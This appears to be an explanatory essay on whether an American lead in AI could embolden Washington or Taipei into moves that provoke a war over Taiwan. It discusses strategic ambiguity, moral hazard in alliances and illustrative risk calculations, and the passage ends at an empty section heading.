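# Whether an American lead in AI would make Washington or Taipei take risks that bring on a war over Taiwan

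## Taiwan's status, American policy and what an AI lead would be

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.2 million people across a strait from mainland China. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island as its territory and reserves the right to take it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no defence treaty with it, and American presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would fight for it. Taiwanese factories make more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including those that run the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An American lead in AI could deter Beijing from attacking, or it could make Washington and Taipei less careful about giving Beijing a reason to attack.

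### How Taiwan governs itself and what Beijing claims

Much of the dispute goes back to the island's official name, the Republic of China (ROC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the ROC began on the mainland in 1912 and took over Taiwan from Japan in 1945. Four years later the Communists won the Chinese civil war and founded the PRC, and the ROC government retreated to Taiwan. Its ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), kept the island under martial law until 1987. Taiwanese voters first elected their president directly in 1996, and since 2000 the presidency has passed peacefully between the two main parties three times.

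President Lai Ching-te, who took office in May 2024, belongs to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) and says that Taiwan is already a sovereign country. The KMT prefers engagement with the PRC and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. It controls the legislature together with a smaller party. David Sacks judged in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026) that the DPP had emerged from the local elections of 28 November 2026 better placed for the presidential race of January 2028.

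Taiwan still operates under the ROC's name and constitution, whatever its presidents assert. Under the status quo, Taiwan governs itself without formal independence, and neither side of the strait settles the dispute by force. Formal independence would be a legal change, such as a new constitution or a declaration, that ended Taiwan's constitutional tie to China.

In *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, the political scientist Templeman (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party can live with Taiwan's present autonomy, as it has for 75 years, but would treat formal independence as a cause for war because it would end any prospect of unification. He also finds little support for the common view that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has moved from deterring independence to compelling unification. Other analysts think Beijing no longer has any credible commitment to a peaceful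 settlement. If Templeman is right, what Taipei and Washington do has a large effect on whether war comes, but the effect is much smaller if Xi is working to his own timetable.

The PRC put its threat into statute on 14 March 2005. Article 8 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) commits the state to "non-peaceful means" in any of three cases:

1. "Taiwan independence" forces bring about the fact of secession, under any name or by any means.
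2. "Major incidents" occur that would entail secession.
3. The possibilities for peaceful reunification run out completely.

The cabinet and the Central Military Commission decide when one of these cases has arisen, and they need only report promptly to the legislature's Standing Committee afterwards. The law defines none of the terms. The third case does not require Taipei to do anything, which is why Glaser (2026) suggests in *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations* that Beijing could revise the law and promise not to use force as long as Taiwan does not seek formal independence. Under the current text, Chinese leaders could decide that peaceful unification had become hopeless even if Taiwan left its constitution alone. An American military advantage that looked permanent might push them towards that conclusion, though this is an inference from the wording of the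 law.

### The documents behind American policy

Until 1 January 1979, the United States recognized the ROC as the government of all China. Its policy since then has rested on three joint communiqués with the PRC, an act of Congress and a set of promises to Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. “One-China” Policy and Taiwan* (2025) quotes most of these.

In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the strait regard Taiwan as part of one China. In the second communiqué, of December 1978, it "recognizes" the PRC as China's sole legal government but again only "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan. The difference is deliberate, since acknowledging a claim means taking note of it without endorsing it. President Carter also gave notice that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with the ROC. In the third communiqué,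 of August 1982, the Reagan administration declared that, with Beijing's stated policy of peaceful reunification "in mind", it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Later administrations have kept selling arms, arguing that the PRC has not reduced its threat to the island.

Congress, worried about what Carter's switch of diplomatic recognition to Beijing would do to Taiwan's security, passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979. The act requires the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability" and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. It leaves open whether American forces would use that capacity to defend Taiwan.

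Reagan sent Taiwan's president six statements, now known as the Six Assurances, in July 1982, while his diplomats were still negotiating the third communiqué. He stated that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them beforehand, to mediate, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act or to take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan, and that it would never press Taiwan to negotiate with the PRC. In the version that Taiwan's president first heard, five of the six are in the past tense and record what American negotiators had not conceded by that summer. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) notes that this leaves it unclear how far they guide later presidents. This became a practical question in May 2026, when President Trump, who was holding back a $14 billion arms package, said he had discussed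 arms sales with Xi "in great detail".

American officials usually summarize the policy by saying that the United States opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side, does not support Taiwan's independence, and will accept any outcome the two sides reach peacefully. Beijing would like Washington to say that it *opposes* independence. According to China's top diplomat, Xi urged Trump to use that wording at the White House in September 2026.

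### Strategic ambiguity and its two audiences

Strategic ambiguity is the American practice of not saying whether the United States would fight for Taiwan. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* (2020) distinguishes this practice from the goal it serves, which Richard Bush, a former American official who worked on Taiwan, called dual deterrence. Washington wants to stop China from attacking without provocation and Taiwan from provoking an avoidable war by declaring independence.

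An essay in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, gives the reasoning. Chinese leaders who do not know how the United States would respond may assume the worst and hold back. Taiwanese leaders who do not know how much help would arrive have reason to avoid moves towards independence. That restraint also reassures Beijing, giving it less cause to use force.

Beijing must think American intervention likely enough to fear it, and Taipei must think it too unlikely to rely on. Ideally, the chance of intervention would be high after an unprovoked attack and low in a war that Taipei brought on. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes an implicit precondition that draws this distinction: observers have long taken American policy to include some commitment to intervene if Washington judges Beijing, and not Taipei, to be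 at fault. Anything that made a war over Taiwan look easier for the United States to fight, including AI, might well raise both probabilities.

American presidents have differed on whether to commit to defending Taiwan. Joe Biden pledged to defend it militarily. When a reporter asked Trump in May 2026 whether he would, he replied that only he knew the answer. In a television interview on the same trip, he complained that the Taiwanese were "going independent because they want to get into a war" and were counting on American support. Lai rejected the charge that Taiwan wanted to provoke a war. Trump offered no evidence about Taiwanese motives, so his remark proves little about Taipei, but it does show that he thought American backing could make Taiwan reckless.

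Analysts disagree about whether ambiguity still works. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that it now obscures American resolve just when Beijing has the capability and incentive to attack, and recommends an open commitment to defend Taiwan against aggression. The Heritage Foundation's *Should the USA Maintain Its Policy of Strategic Ambiguity Towards Taiwan?* replies that an unconditional guarantee could strengthen factions in Taiwan that care less about Beijing's red lines, though it calls formal independence currently a fringe issue there. Templeman expects that Beijing would see a formal guarantee as permanently ruling out unification, and that the guarantee would probably provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Glaser does not want Taipei to be sure of American help in all circumstances, but she warns that if Taiwanese people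 believe the United States will eventually abandon them, they could conclude that unification on Beijing's terms is their only option.

### Three things people mean by an AI lead

From here on, "AI lead" means a margin in AI capability over China that leaders believe gives, or will soon give, a military or economic advantage. The term combines three things that do not always occur together.

An American lead in AI could mean three things. The first is that American laboratories have models that score higher on tests of reasoning, programming and research. The second is that AI gives the United States better drones, submarine detection, cyberattacks or military planning. Turning better models into these military advantages takes procurement, production and training, and an opponent can respond with countermeasures. The third is a belief, held by a president or a general, that the country is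 ahead or soon will be, and that being ahead will be decisive.

Leaders act on what they expect, so their beliefs about AI can change their decisions before any new weapon exists. A Taiwanese president who thinks that American forces will dominate the strait by 2029 can take that into account in 2027, when deciding how far to push a constitutional change. An American president in a crisis can refuse a compromise for the same reason. The expectation could also encourage patience, since someone who expects to be stronger in two years has a reason to wait. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, make a parallel argument about Beijing. If Chinese leaders came to fear that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, they might move against Taiwan, and its chip factories, before the advantage arrived. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick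 think the perceptions of top leaders matter most. Applying their point about Chinese fear to American or Taiwanese confidence is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

Governments can also misjudge AI more easily than they could older weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same technology and each conclude that its own side would probably win.

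### Where the two countries stood in late 2026

In spring 2026 Stanford University's AI Index said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7 percent in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, 2026). On 9 October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

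By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had fallen to twelfth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 47. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026), gives these figures. Part of the drop came from a new version of the test, to which Artificial Analysis had added real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished questions in late October. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new test is fairer because it measures whether a model can do long and difficult work on its own, and that older tests had hidden an existing gap.

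The research group Epoch AI finds that every AI model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted in 2025 that the United States could do without Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, so a war over the island would put the American lead at risk.

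None of these scores measures the second kind of lead. China's military has been building AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and battlefield simulations, and no one can tell from a seven-month gap between chatbots which side's drones would be better at finding the other's ships. Even so, Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there.

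### The claim and the question

Some people conclude that a large enough American lead would keep the peace. They reason that Beijing will attack only if it expects to win with losses it can accept. If AI let American and Taiwanese forces find an invasion fleet sooner, sink it faster and protect their own networks, Chinese leaders would expect to lose and would put off an attack as long as the lead lasted.

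That argument assumes that Washington and Taipei would behave the same with an American AI lead as without one. But leaders who felt protected by the lead might send Taiwan more arms, take steps towards formal independence or bargain harder in a crisis. Any of these moves could raise the chance of war. The question is whether confidence in an AI lead would prompt enough of them to bring on the war that the lead was supposed to prevent. Few authors have made this case about AI in full, so most of the evidence comes from research on alliances and deterrence that does not involve AI.

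## The argument from AI superiority to war, premise by premise

For an American lead in AI to bring on a war over Taiwan by making leaders bolder, five things would have to be true:

1. Leaders in Washington or Taipei believe that the United States is ahead of China in AI, or soon will be, by enough to matter in a war.
2. They infer that bold moves over Taiwan have become safer.
3. They want what those moves would bring.
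4. Chinese leaders find the moves intolerable.
5. The American lead does not deter China from responding with force.

The argument is about destabilizing moves, meaning acts by Washington or Taipei that raise the chance of war. A declaration of independence would almost certainly qualify. A large arms transfer might or might not, since it gives Beijing a grievance but also makes an invasion harder.

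### Where the argument could fail

President Trump can claim that the United States leads in AI without believing that American forces would win a war in the Taiwan Strait. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* points to signs, notably in the 2025 National Security Strategy, that some American policymakers doubt the United States could defeat a Chinese invasion. If the people who would plan the war keep those doubts, a president's pride in American AI may not make Washington much more willing to risk one.

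AI could even deepen commanders' doubts, the political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues on AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Fearon expects AI to speed up the hacking of military networks. Commanders would then not know whether an enemy was already inside their systems, or whether a failure was sabotage or their own fault. If both sides had this problem, he thinks, each would be a little more reluctant to start a complicated operation. A side that could clear intruders from its own networks while disabling the other's would have good reason for confidence, but Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

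Even leaders who believe in the lead might not think it makes bold moves safe. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s, or a first strike on Pyongyang in the early 2000s, although it was far stronger than either opponent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that at some points in the Cold War American planners deliberately built their nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. These cases are good evidence that an American president would not attack China merely because he could. They are weaker evidence that he would not sell missiles to Taiwan or refuse a compromise, because he could do either while telling himself that he was avoiding war.

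Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an aggressor expects new technology to bring a quick and fairly easy victory. Germany trusted its railways and industry in 1914, and the United States trusted precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. But these examples leave out confident states that stayed at peace, so they don't show how often such confidence leads to war. The leaders in these cases also meant to attack, whereas Washington and Taipei would be hoping to avoid a war.

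Better AI might make leaders more careful, too. In the opening chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps expects AGI to help governments simulate a blockade or sanctions and to alert them to consequences they had missed. A Taiwanese president could use such a system to simulate a constitutional change and then decide against it. Kreps accepts that the same system could compound a bad assumption if officials treated its answers as neutral truth.

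The argument also assumes that leaders want to take the steps that an AI lead would make less dangerous. Mateusz complains that people who urge the United States to win the AI race seldom say what it should do with the advantage. Neither government seems determined to make the largest moves on Taiwan. Trump has delayed a big arms package, and Lai's opponents control the legislature. American interests may be shifting, though. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) describes Taiwan as the factory floor of American leadership in AI and warns against letting China control it. That gives Washington a reason to arm the island and commit to it more firmly, but also a reason to avoid a war that could destroy the factories.

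On Templeman's reading, Beijing would not tolerate a new constitution that cut Taiwan's tie to China, but it would tolerate a routine arms sale. The United States has sold Taiwan arms for more than four decades without a war. Smaller steps could still become intolerable in combination, because the Anti-Secession Law lets Chinese leaders decide for themselves when peaceful unification has become impossible.

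Fearon's work on nuclear weapons supports the claim that an American lead in AI would not deter China. He compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decided the outcome, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A side can keep bidding even after it has lost on the battlefield. The balance of interests therefore matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces, and Fearon lists Taiwan among the issues that states might care about enough to run such risks.

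On this view, better drones and sensors would not take away China's ability to respond. AI would do that only if it let the United States destroy China's nuclear forces in one strike or stop nearly every warhead. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. A country facing a near-perfect missile shield could use decoys or smuggle bombs in. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but still has not been able to make North Korea stop developing its own.

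None of this proves that China would fight. Chinese leaders who expected to lose a war might well tolerate an arms sale and wait. But they might fight over Taiwan's formal independence even if they expected to lose, if they thought that accepting it would be worse for them than defeat.

### The case that superiority keeps the peace

Someone who favours superiority can accept that it would make leaders bolder but still deny that it would make war more likely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which Mateusz quotes at length. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition. In his view, its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a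 superior foe.

Technology can also make a promise of defence easier to believe. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, recommends technology that improves American prospects in a war and makes mobilization cheaper, because a rival would then take American commitments to third countries more seriously. Chinese leaders who doubt that American forces would defend Taiwan might doubt it less if intervening looked cheaper and more likely to succeed.

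Fearon also gives a military reason. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once more than one state has it, because an attacker who wants territory has to cross open ground, where better sensors can find him and more accurate weapons can hit him. An invasion fleet would have to cross about a hundred miles of open water to reach Taiwan, though Fearon does not apply his argument to the strait. He also warns that China could use AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Chinese missiles already threaten American bases and ships in the western Pacific, so giving up the lead would also be dangerous.

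The strongest reply combines these points. A lead would lower the chance of war both when everyone behaves cautiously and after a provocation. If both fall, a little extra boldness may not raise the overall chance of war, and we can calculate how much boldness would.

### A worked example

Let *m* be the chance that Washington or Taipei makes a destabilizing move over some fixed period. Let *w1* be the chance of war if they make one, and *w0* the chance of war if they do not. Then:

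War risk = *m* · *w1* + (1 − *m*) · *w0*

The numbers below are invented. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| | *m* | *w1* | *w0* | War risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.9% |
| Lead, same behaviour | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 1.0% |
| Lead, bolder behaviour | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 2.6% |

If leaders behave as they did before, the lead cuts the risk of war roughly in half. But if they become four times as likely to make a destabilizing move, the risk is higher than it was without the lead. This happens even though the lead makes war less likely both after a move and without one, because war is still more likely after a move. Similarly, if engineers make both a motorway and a mountain road safer, total crashes can still rise if drivers start taking the more dangerous mountain road much more often.

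The break-even point is the value of *m* at which the risk with a lead equals the original 1.9 percent:

0.06*m* + 0.004(1 − *m*) = 0.019, so *m* = 0.015 / 0.056 ≈ 0.27

In this example, the chance of a destabilizing move would have to rise from 10 percent to about 27 percent before the lead did more harm than good, so a small increase in boldness would not be enough to support the argument.

Under other assumptions, a lead could make Washington or Taipei bolder still without raising the risk of war. If the lead deterred China so well that the chance of war after a destabilizing move fell below 1.9 percent, no amount of boldness could push the total risk above its old level. Or the main danger may be an attack that Beijing launches on its own timetable, whatever Taipei does. In that case *w0* might be 5 percent without a lead and 2 percent with one, the same proportional cut as before. With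 everything else unchanged, the fourfold rise in *m* then accompanies a fall in the risk of war from 5.5 percent to 3.6 percent, and the break-even value of *m* is about 0.88. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether Xi is deterring independence or compelling unification, which is disputed.

The formula treats all destabilizing moves as alike, but leaders who felt safer might choose bigger ones. In that case, *w1* would fall by less than the lead alone would suggest, or might even rise, which would strengthen the argument for danger.

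### Why leaders might take more risk

Leaders could become bolder because they have correctly judged that the risk has fallen. In the table, a destabilizing move adds 9 percentage points to the chance of war without a lead and 5.6 points with one. A president who values the move at 7 percent of the harm a war would do should therefore refrain without a lead and go ahead with one. This is emboldenment, or taking more risk because one's own or a protector's strength has grown. If enough leaders reason this way, total risk can still rise.

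Restraining this president would require changing what he stands to gain or lose, because he already has the odds right and better intelligence would not change his mind. Beijing could offer something in return for restraint, or Washington could choose stability over advantage, as it sometimes did in the Cold War. He might also be right that the gain justifies the risk, though people in other countries could reasonably disagree.

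Leaders may also take more risks when other people would bear part of the loss. Brookings puts the likely death toll of a war over Taiwan in the tens or hundreds of thousands for each combatant, and the economic cost to the world in the tens of trillions of dollars. No single government would bear all of that. If a Taiwanese president expected Americans to absorb half of Taiwan's losses, he would treat a 9-point increase in the chance of war as if it were 4.5 points, and he might take the risk even without an American lead in AI. A lead could make this worse if he expected more American help because of it. Economists call this moral hazard, and there are formal models of it in alliances. American officials could also take risks whose harm would fall mostly on people in Taiwan.

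The remedy is to make whoever takes the risk bear more of the loss. Washington could make a conditional commitment, promising to defend Taiwan unless Taipei provoked the attack. Taipei could ask for a say in American decisions that put the island in danger.

Leaders may also misjudge how much a move raises the chance of war. Suppose a president thinks the benefit of a move is 4 percent as large as the harm of a war, and believes the move adds 2 percentage points to the chance of one, when it actually adds 5.6. He goes ahead, but would not have done so if he had known the true figure. This error is easy to make because AI is so hard to measure, and there is extensive evidence on how leaders misjudge their chances in war. This president needs better estimates, from analysts who are free to tell him that the lead is smaller than he thinks or that it would not help much in the strait.

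A conditional American commitment would be the wrong remedy for a Taiwanese president who took risks because he was sure that no war was coming. He would not expect to need American help, so the condition would hardly affect him. It might also weaken deterrence, because Beijing could hope to pass off its own attack as a response to provocation.

### What writers on the AI race say about Taiwan

Most of the literature on AI rivalry mentions Taiwan only briefly. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the strait more likely to become a war. They worry that automation would leave leaders less time to decide, that neither side would know how strong the other was, and that each would fear falling behind. These reasons have little to do with an AI lead making one side bolder. Rendall and colleagues come closest to that argument when they warn that both sides might expect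 to win.

The RAND collection gives Taiwan about as much space. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, calls Taiwan a potential flash point. His main military worries are a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can stop them, and an attack by a state that fears a rival's next AI system. Karl Mueller of RAND says in a footnote that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry.

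Several of these writers describe how fear could lead to war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack before anyone finishes building it. The rival might hope to keep the war limited by striking only data centres and chip factories. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage makes a race dangerous. It recommends making the AI industry resilient, so that an attacker would have less to gain.

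Fear and boldness lead to war through different people's decisions. Fear could lead Chinese leaders to attack because they expected to be weaker later, even if Washington and Taipei had done nothing new about Taiwan. In the formula, it raises *w0*. If *w0* rose to 1.5 percent while *m* stayed at 10 percent and *w1* at 6 percent, the risk of war would be just under 2 percent, slightly higher than with no lead, even though boldness had not increased. Boldness affects leaders in Washington and Taipei and raises *m*. Resilient data centres might calm the fear but would not prevent a reckless constitutional change.

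Beijing might not be frightened enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, although they think an obvious and very rapid leap in AI might change that. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, take what it could through espionage, and then put the technology to better use.

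Few authors state the boldness argument directly. The closest is the Brookings commentary on new technology and easy victory, which warns American and Chinese leaders that a partial advantage in AI will not make a future war easy, but does not discuss Taiwan. Mueller lists "hubris" and "perceived invincibility" among the states of mind an AI race could produce in leaders, and adds that deterrence would also have to fail before war broke out, then turns to preventive attacks.

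Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues examine a related worry in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). According to RAND's summary, an AI advantage could convince leaders that they had new opportunities for aggression, and cheaper wars could lower the barriers to starting one. They still think a major war is unlikely to start this way, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. A little survey evidence supports their view. The RAND dissertation found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, and that moral arguments had the largest effect.

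All of these warnings concern a state that decides to attack. A government in Taipei emboldened by an American lead in AI would be in a different position, since it would not want a war and would be relying on American strength to prevent one.

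## Moral hazard: how a protector's strength can change what the protected party risks

The idea of moral hazard comes from insurance. A motorist whose insurer pays for repairs still doesn't want to crash, but a crash would cost her less, so she has less reason to drive slowly. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) notes that some old treaties resemble insurance policies. In 1656 Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses in case of attack, and France promised Brandenburg 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery. A ruler who can count on 5,000 extra soldiers may refuse a demand that he would otherwise have accepted.

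The comparison with insurance is limited, though, because insuring a car does not change the chance of a hailstorm, while Beijing would certainly consider how much help Taiwan could expect. Protection therefore changes the adversary's behaviour as well as the protected party's, and it can make the adversary more careful while making the protected party less so.

Moral hazard can lead to entrapment, in which an ally's conduct pulls its protector into a war the protector would have chosen to avoid. But either can occur without the other. Taipei could take a risk because it counted on American help, and still avoid war. Or a Taiwanese president could draw the United States into a war that he would have provoked even without American support.

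A protected state may also spend less on its own forces because it expects its protector to make up the difference. This free-riding is a form of moral hazard, since the state takes fewer precautions against a loss that others will share. Free-riding makes Taiwan an easier target, whereas a provocation gives Beijing a reason to attack. Washington can reduce free-riding by insisting that Taiwan buy more weapons, but those weapons might make a Taiwanese president more willing to provoke Beijing.

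Suppose instead that Taiwan built its own AI-guided drones and felt bolder because of them. Taiwanese people would still bear the losses if their president misjudged, so this would not be moral hazard, and no change in American promises would remove that boldness.

### Taipei's calculation

Imagine that a Taiwanese government values a step towards formal independence at 10, and that the step carries a 20 percent risk of a war costing Taiwan 100. These numbers, like the others in this section, are only illustrations. Without outside help the expected loss is 20, twice the gain, so the government refrains. Now let *r* be the chance that the United States intervenes, and *k* the share of Taiwan's loss that its intervention would avert. Then:

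Expected loss = 20 · (1 − *r* · *k*)

| Chance of intervention (*r*) | Share of loss averted (*k*) | Expected loss | Taipei's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 12 | Refrains |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 11.6 | Refrains |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 8.8 | Moves |
| 0, because help lapses after a provocation | any | 20 | Refrains |

Taipei goes ahead once *r* · *k*, the chance that the United States intervenes times the share of the loss that intervention would avert, passes 0.5. An American lead in AI would raise *k* directly, because better sensors and interceptors would save more of Taiwan's ports and people. If the chance of intervention is 70 percent, raising *k* from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the product from 0.42 to 0.56, which is enough for Taipei to go ahead. If the chance is only 50 percent, Taipei would gain nothing by going ahead even if intervention averted the whole loss.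 So a Taiwanese president who trusts American technology but doubts that Washington would intervene has little reason to take more risks.

A lead raises *r* only if Washington also becomes more willing to fight. It might, since a war with fewer losses is easier to join. But *r* could also fall while *k* rose, for instance if the United States learned to make its most advanced chips at home and needed Taiwan less. Taipei also can't infer *r* from American statements. According to War on the Rocks, the United States might or might not fight, depending on the circumstances, and in a crisis nobody would look to an administration's past rhetoric for the answer.

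The table holds the risk of war at 20 percent. If Beijing's fear of American AI lowered that risk to 12 percent, the expected loss in the top row would fall from 12 to 7.2. Taipei would then move because the danger had really fallen, even though *r* and *k* had not changed.

Only some of the boldness in the table is moral hazard in the strict sense, because *k* combines losses that shift to Americans with losses that disappear. In the row where Taipei moves, it comes out ahead by 1.2. If the United States would lose 40 by intervening, Taipei's step adds 0.2 · 0.7 · 40 = 5.6 to America's expected losses, and the two countries together are worse off by 4.4. Taipei goes ahead because it ignores the 5.6. If AI let the United States intervene mostly with uncrewed ships and aircraft, losing only 5, America's expected loss would be 0.7, and the two countries together would gain 0.5. Taipei would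 then be taking little or no risk at Washington's expense, but it would still be raising the chance of a war that would kill a great many people, including Chinese people, whose losses this calculation leaves out.

### Between abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in a 1984 article, *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, that states in an alliance fear both abandonment, in which their partner does not turn up when war comes, and entrapment, in which their partner draws them into a war. A firm promise eases the partner's fear of abandonment but makes entrapment more likely for the protector. A vague promise does the reverse. In Snyder's later work, as Benson and colleagues summarize it, a state that mainly fears entrapment uses its bargaining power to get loose terms, and one that mainly fears abandonment holds out for firm ones.

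A state that fears being drawn into an ally's war may still make a large commitment if it needs the alliance enough. When France and Russia negotiated an alliance in the early 1890s, the Russians worried that it might lead to a war between France and Germany over Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had annexed. They still promised France 700,000 to 800,000 troops, about half their fighting force, because they felt exposed to Germany themselves and wanted the alliance's protection. An American government that depended on Taiwan's chip factories to stay ahead in AI might likewise accept a risk of being drawn into war that it would refuse for a less useful partner.

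Snyder's remedy, much like dual deterrence, was to convince the adversary that the protector will fight but leave the ally in doubt. Brett Benson doubts that a protector can keep this up in public. He thinks that trying to fool both sides might fail, since each can see that the protector has reason to mislead the other. But *Constructing International Security* (Benson 2012) argues that uncertainty can still work, because it leaves part of the risk with the ally.

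An AI lead makes the dilemma worse in one way. Benson argues that the more an ally expects to gain from its protector's help, the more that help distorts its behaviour, so powerful protectors have to be especially careful. A strong protector could try to limit the damage by promising only a fixed amount of aid, but Benson thinks the ally might not believe the limit, since a country that has entered a war badly wants to win it. For example, an American president who had sent a hundred AI-guided submarines to the strait and was losing would find it hard to withhold another hundred.

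### When a bolder ally keeps the peace

Benson and colleagues show that moral hazard can also prevent wars. An adversary who knows that an ally's help has made its target readier to fight may decide not to threaten the target at all. Benson and colleagues take up an objection by the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus that people who blame wars on moral hazard often fail to explain why the adversary does not simply back down.

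In their model, a challenger decides whether to threaten a target. If it does, the target either yields part of what is at stake or fights. The target knows how much a war would harm it, but the challenger does not. An ally has promised the target a certain amount of help if war comes.

Suppose the whole stake is worth 1, the challenger demands half, and the challenger would win a war 30 percent of the time. The target's losses from the fighting itself are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the target yields, it loses 0.5. If it fights, it loses 0.3 of the stake on average plus its losses from the fighting, so without help it fights only if those losses are below 0.2. Each bit of help raises this limit by the same amount.

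What happens next depends on whether the challenger prefers war to the status quo. War is worth 0.3 to it, minus its own costs. If those costs are 0.4, the challenger prefers the status quo and makes threats only because it hopes the target will yield. If they are 0.2, it prefers war.

| Value of the ally's help | Chance that the target fights if threatened | Chance of war in a crisis, if war costs the challenger 0.4 | Chance of war in a crisis, if war costs the challenger 0.2 |
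|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 90% |

When war would cost the challenger 0.4, a moderate promise of help more than doubles the chance of war, because the target fights more often and the challenger still finds the threat worth making. A large promise brings peace, because the challenger expects a fight nine times in ten and leaves the target alone. When war would cost the challenger only 0.2, promising more help just makes war more likely.

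An American lead in AI could move Taiwan into the safer of these two situations. Benson and colleagues extend the model to cover help that improves the target's chance of winning. Suppose AI cut the challenger's chance of victory from 30 to 15 percent, and fighting lowered its payoff by 0.2. War would then be worth less to the challenger than the status quo, and enough help could deter it from attacking. This is a serious argument for superiority because its premise is that Taipei would become bolder and that the boldness would be useful.

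But the target in the model can only resist. It cannot declare independence or do anything else that makes peace less attractive to the challenger. Suppose Taiwan could declare independence, and that doing so lowered the value of peace to Beijing from 0 to −0.3. Beijing would then prefer a war worth −0.1, which it would otherwise have avoided, even if Taiwan were certain to fight. This step goes beyond the published model, but it matches Templeman's view of what Beijing would fight over. American protection may well keep the peace if it encourages Taipei to refuse Beijing's demands, but it could cause a war if it encourages Taipei to change its constitution.

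The model also assumes that everyone believes the ally's promise, and that the ally is itself a potential target that might need help in return. Neither is true of the United States and Taiwan. Benson and colleagues describe a different model, by the political scientist Amy Yuen, in which a state with a protector may still make small concessions to avoid war if war would harm it badly enough. Taiwan's leaders have more reason than most to behave this way, because a war would be fought largely on and around Taiwan.

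### Ambiguity as the best policy

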